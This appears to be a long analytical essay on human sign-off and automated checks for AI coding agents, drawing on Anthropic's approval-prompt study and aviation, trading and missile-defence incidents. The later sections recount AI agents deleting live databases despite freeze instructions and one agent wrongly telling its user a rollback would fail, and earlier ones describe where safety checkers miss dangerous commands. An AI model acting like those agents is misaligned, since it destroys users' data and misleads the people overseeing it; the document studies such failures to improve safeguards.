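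*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Too many requests can lead people to switch off review, which lowers the catch rate to zero.

Automation can also replace one cause of missed attacks with another. Security analysts have long spent much of their time dismissing false alarms, which makes real attacks easier to overlook. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of these analysts. As they hand more of the sorting to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that the model misses and nobody looks for. Interviews cannot measure how often this happens, but the concern is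 plausible. Removing alerts relieves the analysts' fatigue, but they then have to trust the software about the alerts they no longer see.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest direct test of approval prompts on 7 August 2026, when it announced that an automated checker would replace manual approval as the default for many Claude Code users. The checker is a separate AI model that examines an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

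A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, approving the agent's requests as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The checker then judged the same commands.

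The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have assumed that the agent knew what it was doing (automation bias), or they may not have understood the commands. The study cannot separate these explanations.

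#### Why the figure may not apply elsewhere

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify a change to it. The commands it counted as clearly dangerous are also likely to resemble those it built its checker to block. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The version of the checker in use at the time missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

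The testers also had nothing at stake, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment set up for the study. An engineer who would have to restore a destroyed database that night has more reason to read the prompt. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But pilots who were only told they would be accountable did no better than the rest, so naming a responsible person may not be enough. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

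Evidence from real work partly answers the objection about stakes. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, in which people were using the agent for their own purposes. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. However, users chose their own settings, and those with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm. The comparison makes it less likely that the test environment alone caused the testers' poor result, but it does not provide a catch rate for engineers working on their own systems.

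The experiment also gives no figure for how often the checker blocked harmless actions, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier post's test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

People miss most dangerous commands, but they could still review whatever the checker allows. In the published figures, this would have stopped six more commands, which the testers rejected after the checker had allowed them. The checker stopped 800 commands that the testers approved.

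| | Checker stopped it | Checker missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the checker raises the number of stopped commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Designers often estimate the combined miss rate of two checks by multiplying their individual miss rates, which is valid only if the two err independently. Here, that would mean the testers were as likely to stop a command the checker missed as any other. They stopped only 5.2% of the commands the checker missed, compared with 14.6% of those it stopped. The testers missed 86.4% of all commands and the checker missed 11.0%, so multiplying predicts that both would miss 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5%, or about 100 commands. They both missed 110.

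If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the checker's 116 misses. They stopped six, and a result that low would then occur by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred. This calculation treats every command as a separate case, so it is less reliable if many testers saw the same few commands. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to almost any person or machine that judges them by their text.

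Even 16 extra catches would have been few, so the main problem in this study is the testers' low catch rate. With better reviewers, shared blind spots would matter more. A reviewer who stops half of all dangerous commands would stop 58 of the checker's 116 misses if their errors were independent of the checker's. If their catch rate fell on those misses by the same proportion as the testers' did, they would stop only about 22.

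People and machines sometimes make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that included both people and AI did better than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. A doctor's training and clinical experience differ from an AI model's. Petrov could doubt his computers because he knew things about nuclear strategy that they did not take into account. But a tester who sees one line of code in an unfamiliar project knows little that could add to the checker's information.

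Adding a second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from the automation and to miss events it failed to flag. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

### Why people reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action and 39% of whole plans presented for approval. The company takes the 97% approval rate for single actions as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

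Plans probably deserve rejection more often. A user may reject a harmless plan because it uses the wrong library or reflects a misunderstanding of the request. Many of those rejections are instructions about what to build, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch harmful plans.

A plan also gives the reviewer more information than a single command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval systems and finds that plans are among the most informative things an agent can show, whereas most products ask people to approve one line of raw command text. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the command is safe.

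Refusing a plan also takes less effort than refusing a command. The user can ask for another plan before the work starts, but refusing a command interrupts a task already under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. An approval prompt has the same imbalance if "yes" takes one key and "no" means working out what to do instead.

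Finally, people see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less chance to tire of them. The two percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from fatigue rather than the other differences. Researchers could find out by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a single command for others.

Even if people read plans more carefully, approving a plan does not determine what the agent will do later. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. Agents also tend to try another way to carry out an action after a refusal, so refusing one request does not always prevent the action.

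### When adding a person makes the result worse

In the tester study, adding people to the checker could only increase the number of dangerous commands stopped, because either could block a command. In most systems that combine people and AI, the person makes the final decision and can overrule the machine even when it is right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. On tasks in which people chose between set options, that shortfall was 0.27.

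The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better, adding AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single research project illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
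| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Participants could recognise many of the AI's mistakes about birds. With hotel reviews, they did barely better than chance, so they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one when they overruled the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

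These results apply only partly to sign-off, because an approver can usually refuse an action but not substitute another, and because the experiments measured overall accuracy rather than performance on the rare disasters that sign-off is meant to prevent. The results are most relevant when an organisation lets a person release actions that a checker has blocked. If the testers had been able to release blocked commands, and had judged them as they did in the study, the testers and the checker together would have stopped 143 dangerous commands instead of 943. A warning from the checker would presumably have made the testers more careful, so the true number would fall between the two.

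Berger, Burton and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), they re-examined all 74 papers it covered and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to distrust a machine. The typical study also gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

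People and machines together tended to do better than either alone when people received both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.30), but worse when they received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). The positive estimate is uncertain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. Still, the results suggest that poor joint performance may come partly from how people work with the machine rather than from a fixed human limit. Many approvers also get no feedback. For example, a clerk who refuses a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

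### What a low catch rate does to the value of sign-off

In the earlier cost test, the reviewer caught half of all bad actions. With one bad action in a thousand and a loss of $5 million, each review was worth $2,500. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the value falls to 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000,000 = $680. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates in the study and gives the smallest loss that would justify a $35 review.

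| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value for a $5 million decision | Smallest loss worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 50% | $2,500 | $70,000 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $850 | About $206,000 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $680 | About $257,000 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $250 | $700,000 |
| Average tester, added to the checker | 0.57% more | $28 | About $6.1 million |

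For a decision this grave, review by even a tired reviewer is worth several times its cost if there is no other safeguard. The low catch rate matters more for moderately serious decisions. Review was justified for a possible $100,000 loss at a 50% catch rate, but at 13.6% it prevents only $13.60 of expected harm.

In the last row, human review is no longer worth its cost for the $5 million decision either. Once the checker is in place, the average tester adds only six catches in 1,053, worth about $28 per decision, while the review costs $35. A manager who assumed that the checker and the tester erred independently would have expected about 16 extra catches, worth $75 per decision, and would have kept the reviewer.

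That result applies to the kind of review the testers gave, in the middle of other work and with little information. The $35 pays for five minutes of attention, and someone who spends five minutes on one serious action should do better than someone clicking through a stream of prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For the $5 million decision, review covers its cost if the reviewer stops about 6.4% of the bad actions that the checker misses, slightly more than the 5.2% that the testers stopped. A reviewer who stopped 30% of them would be worth about $165 per decision. For a $50,000 decision, however, even a reviewer who stopped all of them would be worth only $5.50.

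## Decisions a person is too slow to approve

The strongest objection to requiring sign-off for every grave action is that waiting for a person sometimes causes harm, and would do so even if reviewers never made a mistake.

The earlier example of the cost test put the cost of delay, *D*, at $20, but when the action is a protective one, *D* can be as large as the damage from the accident it should have prevented. Suppose a plant's protection system is right 99 times out of 100 when it calls for a shutdown, and a needless shutdown costs $1 million. A reviewer who catches half of the false calls saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million = $5,000 per call. If the reviewer's answer comes too late in the other 99 cases, and each late shutdown does $10 million of damage, the wait costs 0.99 × $10 million = $9.9 million per call. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $10,000 per call.

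### The time budget

A person can approve an action in time only if

**detecting + understanding + deciding + acting < time until the harm**

Response time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until the action takes effect, including the time it takes to pass on the approver's answer. The average response time is not enough to judge by, because an approver who usually answers in 20 seconds but is away from the desk one night in ten will miss the deadline on those nights.

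A collision over southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows how quickly some decisions must be made. A Boeing cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. At 21:34:56, the planes' linked collision-avoidance computers, known as TCAS, told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds later.

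Suppose the Boeing's crew had needed the air traffic controller's approval before descending. They actually radioed him about their descent 23 seconds after the advisory. His instruction to the Tupolev had taken almost 8 seconds to say, and the Boeing reached the advised rate of descent 12 seconds after its pilot switched off the autopilot. Together, these steps would have taken about 43 seconds, 7 more than the 36 available, without allowing the controller any time to think. If the crew had called within 3 seconds, the total would have fallen to about 23. That would have left 13 seconds for the controller to understand the conflict and for the aircraft to move apart.

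At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, systems at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began sending staff automatic emails about an error in its trading software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had about 89 minutes to act before then. If an engineer had needed 15 minutes to notice the emails, 40 to trace the fault, 5 to decide to disconnect the faulty server and 5 to do it, the total would have been 65 minutes, leaving about 24 minutes before the market opened.

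The time budget shows only whether a person could act in time, and nobody at Knight used the time available. The system sent 97 such emails before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

### Machines that act first

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without human approval. If pressure, temperature or power crosses a preset limit, the system inserts control rods into the core within seconds, which stops the chain reaction. Operators can also trigger a shutdown themselves. The shutdown is automatic because some faults develop faster than a person could read the instruments, and a needless shutdown mainly costs the plant some electricity sales.

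The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system briefly takes control to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. The U.S. Air Force requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog.

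Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a case in which the pilot was unconscious and could not have approved anything. The laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots saved. These totals leave out any needless or harmful activations, so they do not measure overall reliability. The case for automatic action is still strong here because the aircraft can calculate when it will hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always the right response, and a false alarm usually takes up only a few seconds of the pilot's time.

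#### Two instructions over Überlingen

At Überlingen, the air traffic controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) gave the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the crew to descend at 21:34:49. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb. A copilot pointed this out, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

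BFU found that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either plan could have worked, but the crews followed different ones. The rules had not settled which took priority: the Tupolev's manual put air traffic control first, and international guidance left the choice to pilots' judgement. Letting each crew approve or refuse the TCAS instruction would have been dangerous even if they could decide instantly, because TCAS plans the two manoeuvres together and one pilot's refusal can defeat both.

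BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It reasoned that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states without qualification that pilots must obey at once, whatever air traffic control has told them.

Pilots often don't follow TCAS collision-avoidance advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), cites a study of a year's radar data from the core of Europe. Crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly, and in 34% of cases they manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Removing the approval step therefore did not remove delays and errors by the pilots, who still had to fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot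 and the pilots' guidance display to help crews follow the advisory.

People could have prevented the collision earlier. A visual warning would have appeared on the controller's radar screen about two and a half minutes before impact, but technicians had put the system into a reduced mode for maintenance, and he did not know the warning was off. He was also working alone while a colleague rested. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning 128 seconds before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. A controller was well placed to separate the aircraft with a simple instruction when two minutes were left, but no longer was with 36 seconds left.

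#### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight's fault began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders once the market opened. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

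Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. Engineers tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

No one could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but people had already set a suitable limit. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million cap, though the software did not stop orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced cap would have stopped the trading within about a second.

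### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Approving a missile launch is harder, because both firing and waiting can kill. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals and would have been targeting the Patriot crew.

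The Patriot crew had formal authority over the launch but about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

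The Patriot crew also had little information they could use to question the computer. The Tornado's identification system should have answered the battery's signal automatically, but it had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A minute was probably enough time to question the classification, but the Patriot crew had neither the training nor the evidence to do it.

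*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second shootdown, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, followed from an attempt to give people more control. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch.

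Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order removed the last barrier to a launch, and the first available launcher fired without anyone specifically approving the shot.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered that unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews in both cases had done what the army trained them to do. The officer is probably an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

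#### What the American inquiry found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But the batteries were also tracking friendly aircraft, which flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

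That ratio makes even a very low error rate dangerous. The two mistaken shootdowns were one in every 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties, but 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements. That 18% also combines different types of target. The nine genuine targets were all ballistic missiles, and the board's summary mentions no genuine anti-radiation missile. A crew that saw the anti-radiation symbol therefore had much less reason to believe it than the system's overall record suggested.

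The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended more operator control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. It also criticised the identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and the weak data links between air-defence units.

Other analysts place the main failure earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces it to a disconnect between the army's users and the software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the army could not have prevented it. Hawley puts more weight on the army's misplaced trust in the automatic mode, which he had warned about in 1992. They disagree about who should have acted, but in both accounts the best chance to prevent the deaths came long before the crew had one minute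 to decide.

### What can replace approval in the moment

One substitute is to give permission in advance by setting operating limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that several weapons have worked this way for decades, including the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships. Under defined conditions, they can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. The approver has time to consult others, run tests and consider what could go wrong before deciding.

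Permission given in advance needs limits that are narrow enough and enforced. The Patriot's limits were too broad, because they covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have. Knight's $2 million limit was narrow enough, but nothing enforced it. A permission can also become outdated when conditions change, so it should state the conditions it assumes and have an expiry date. For example, a permission written for heavy missile attacks needs to be reviewed when almost everything in the air is friendly.

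A person can instead supervise the system and stop it when necessary. The supervisor also has limited time, but can act faster by stopping the system before understanding the fault. Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the firm lost about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, an employee would have had to decide alone, and under pressure, to halt a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Supervisors are also prone to all the attention failures that researchers have measured in reviewers.

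Letting a machine move to a safe state on its own, but requiring a person's approval to leave it, avoids part of that problem. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down by itself, but operators decide when to restart. They have time to make that decision because a restart can usually wait until someone has found the cause. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the software that failed.

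A simple calculation shows when an automatic stop makes sense. If *q* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping prevents and *S* the cost of a needless stop, the machine should stop when *q·H* > (1 − *q*)·*S*, which means when

***q* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)**

With the plant's figures of $10 million for *H* and $1 million for *S*, stopping is right if the alarm has more than a 9% chance of being real. An automatic stop can therefore be justified even if most of the sensor's alarms are false.

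The decisions left to a person need equal care. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the cooling water, and the core partly melted. The operators did not have evidence that the danger had passed, which should be required before leaving a protective state.

Keeping the Patriot launchers on standby was also a form of unequal authority, but badly worded approvals can defeat it. One order covered both readying the launchers and, in effect, firing them. It would have been safer to require a separate approval for each target once the launchers were ready. Training alone might not have prevented the confusion. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, argues that no amount of training can compensate for displays that hide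 what the automation is doing.

### When stopping is dangerous

Unequal authority depends on having a safe state to move to. If a needless stop would do as much harm as a real fault, *S* equals *H* and the alarm has to be right more than half the time, or more than 90% of the time if a needless stop would do nine times as much harm.

A ventilator that switched itself off whenever a sensor gave a strange reading could kill the patient. The two aircraft over Überlingen could not stop, and they would have stayed on course to collide if both had held their height. Keeping a Patriot battery on standby prevents it from shooting down a friendly aircraft, but also from stopping a missile aimed at the troops it is defending.

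A reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown stops the chain reaction, because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, initially at about 6% or 7% of full power. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

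In such cases, designers need something between full operation and a complete stop. A ventilator can sound an alarm and continue at a basic setting, and a trading system can refuse new orders while it finishes those already in progress. JAPCC suggests exploring "graceful degradation", in which a system reduces its functions gradually. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement without taking over completely.

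### Watching the system or judging the shot

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people most want them. He says operators should watch for systemic failure, such as a drift in what the system attacks or a run of strange outputs, instead of checking individual targets. He also says commanders and designers should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people.

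Santoro's main example is a white van in a combat zone. Intelligence has linked a threat to such a van, but most white vans are harmless. Santoro disputes the common view that only a soldier on the spot can judge the van's movements, timing and surroundings. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. In response to the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model, he says that a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive data will probably defeat a tired operator too.

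He also argues that people would still be accountable under his proposal. Military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would extend those distinctions to the people who design, buy and deploy the software. He considers the proposal compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify when people must exercise judgement.

The main objection is that his proposal gives up judgement on individual cases. A monitor who looks for patterns needs to see several errors first, and here each error could kill an aircrew. The Tornado was the Patriot's first victim of the war, so no earlier shootdown could have warned a monitor. Someone who doubted that one track and waited might have saved the crew. Cues that engineers could "in principle" build into a model also don't help until engineers add them, and the Patriot's criteria left out what was known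 about Iraq's weapons.

Santoro could fairly reply that the pattern was visible before the war. Hawley mentions reports of near misses from the 1991 Gulf War, and the identification system's failures in exercises were well known. Someone responsible for watching the whole system could have acted on both. Santoro also objects only to relying mainly on overrides by a rushed operator who knows nothing that the system doesn't. His objection fits the Patriot crew in 2003, who were cut off from the wider air picture, but not a crew with a minute to decide and a working link to other radars, whose judgement could add something to the computer's.

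The two shootdowns therefore support different kinds of oversight. A better-informed crew might have spared the Tornado by judging that one track. The F/A-18 was shot down after interference, a fault in the system itself, produced a false track. A monitor who knew that the radars could produce such tracks would have had a reason to take the batteries out of automatic mode before one appeared.

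## What a sign-off needs in order to count

Even when a person has enough time to decide, an approval step may protect nothing. It is a real safeguard only if it meets five conditions:

- Something outside the automated system blocks the action until a person approves it.
- The request shows the exact action and its consequences.
- The approver has information that does not come only from the system that is asking.
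- The approver has the skill, time and authority to refuse.
- No answer means no action, as with the drone that could not fire without a signal.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the overseer rather than the approval step. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that four things are necessary and together sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

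Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone lacks it if their stop button is broken or if the organisation disregards their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these ineffective choices "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as a real one. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

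An approver can affect the outcome (causal power) if a control outside the automated system blocks the action until it is approved, the default is no action, and the approver has the authority to refuse. A clear request, independent information and relevant skill let the approver understand the decision (epistemic access). Time pressure can undermine both abilities.

The five conditions do much less to ensure that an approver has self-control and the right intentions. An approver who meets all five in the morning may be too tired to read by late afternoon. A release manager whose bonus depends on a Friday launch may understand the danger and approve anyway. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite only the best candidates but also guard against unfairness, when correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look less suitable. An organisation therefore has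 to limit how many requests each approver receives, and choose approvers who lose nothing by refusing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating task and some autonomy help overseers stay attentive.

People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, they may approve actions they doubt.

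According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An approver who lacks any of these is not, which is another reason not to blame someone just because their name is in the log. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how overseers see themselves. After a drone crash in its experiment, participants who'd had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who'd had one.

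Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. An organisation therefore can't use their definition to judge whether its own approval step is good enough. It can learn more from incidents in which a condition was missing.

### Written rules and real blocks

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent made unauthorised changes even after eleven warnings in capital letters.

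The missing condition was a block outside the agent. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had full access to the database. Lemkin had also assumed that his development work and the live application used separate databases, but they shared one.

An enforced approval step would probably have saved the data, because a reviewer should reject every change during a freeze. Once the freeze ended, though, a request to change "the database" might have looked like ordinary development work. Separate development and live databases would have done more than an approval step, because they also protect the live data outside a freeze. Replit chose to separate them automatically, and The Stack quotes its chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that this would prevent such a deletion "categorically". Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss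 changes with the agent without risking live code.

After the deletion, Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, and the agent told him a rollback would not work. It was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements. An approver who asks an agent "can we undo this?" could be misled in the same way, because the answer comes from the system that proposed the action.

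The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 also had written rules. Crane, the firm's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the hosting company's own systems have to enforce the rules.

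Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the name of the storage volume, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't meet that standard, because an agent that can find a volume can probably type its name. Approval by text message or email would meet it if the agent had no access to the phone or inbox.

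Even an enforced confirmation could have failed if it had shown only the agent's command, which identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation was generated after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but a developer who knew that the agent was working in the test environment could easily have made the same guess. To be useful, the confirmation request would have had to state that the volume held the live database and that deleting it would also delete the backups.

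Narrower access would have helped more than an approval step. The agent used an access key that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that the key could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, replies that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious. Those limits might not have been enough, because they restrict where a key works, not what it can do. A key for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment, where the database was. Crane also asks for limits on the type of operation, which would have prevented the deletion if the key had been restricted to changing domains.

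A recent backup stored with another company would have limited the damage by letting Crane start restoring the data immediately. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, while Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Either way, the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. He spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered everything, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell him whether it would be able to.

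### A list and a sentence

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes the night he lost the DataTalks.Club database. He caught one mistake and stopped the agent when he saw a long list of resources that Terraform was creating, but he missed another and let the agent continue when he saw only its reason for deleting them. This is a single incident, and the first mistake may have been easier to spot, but the contrast supports the condition that a request should show the exact action.

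The case failed two other conditions. Terraform's usual confirmation was not a block outside the system, because it is part of the program the agent was running and an option in the command can skip it. Grigorev's knowledge of the clean-up came from the agent, which had loaded the wrong record of his infrastructure. He opened Amazon's own control panel only after the course platform had gone down.

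Restricting the agent's access would again have been more reliable than requiring approval. Grigorev is considering separate Amazon accounts for development and live systems. If the agent's credentials had worked only in an account for the new website, the agent could not have reached the course platform, whichever file it loaded.

He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, because his automatic backups had disappeared along with the database. At around three every morning, an automated job builds a new database from that night's backup, runs a simple query to check that it works, and keeps the copy until the next one is ready. Without a test like this, an organisation does not know whether it can restore its backups. If the live database disappeared again, he would lose about a day's work at most.

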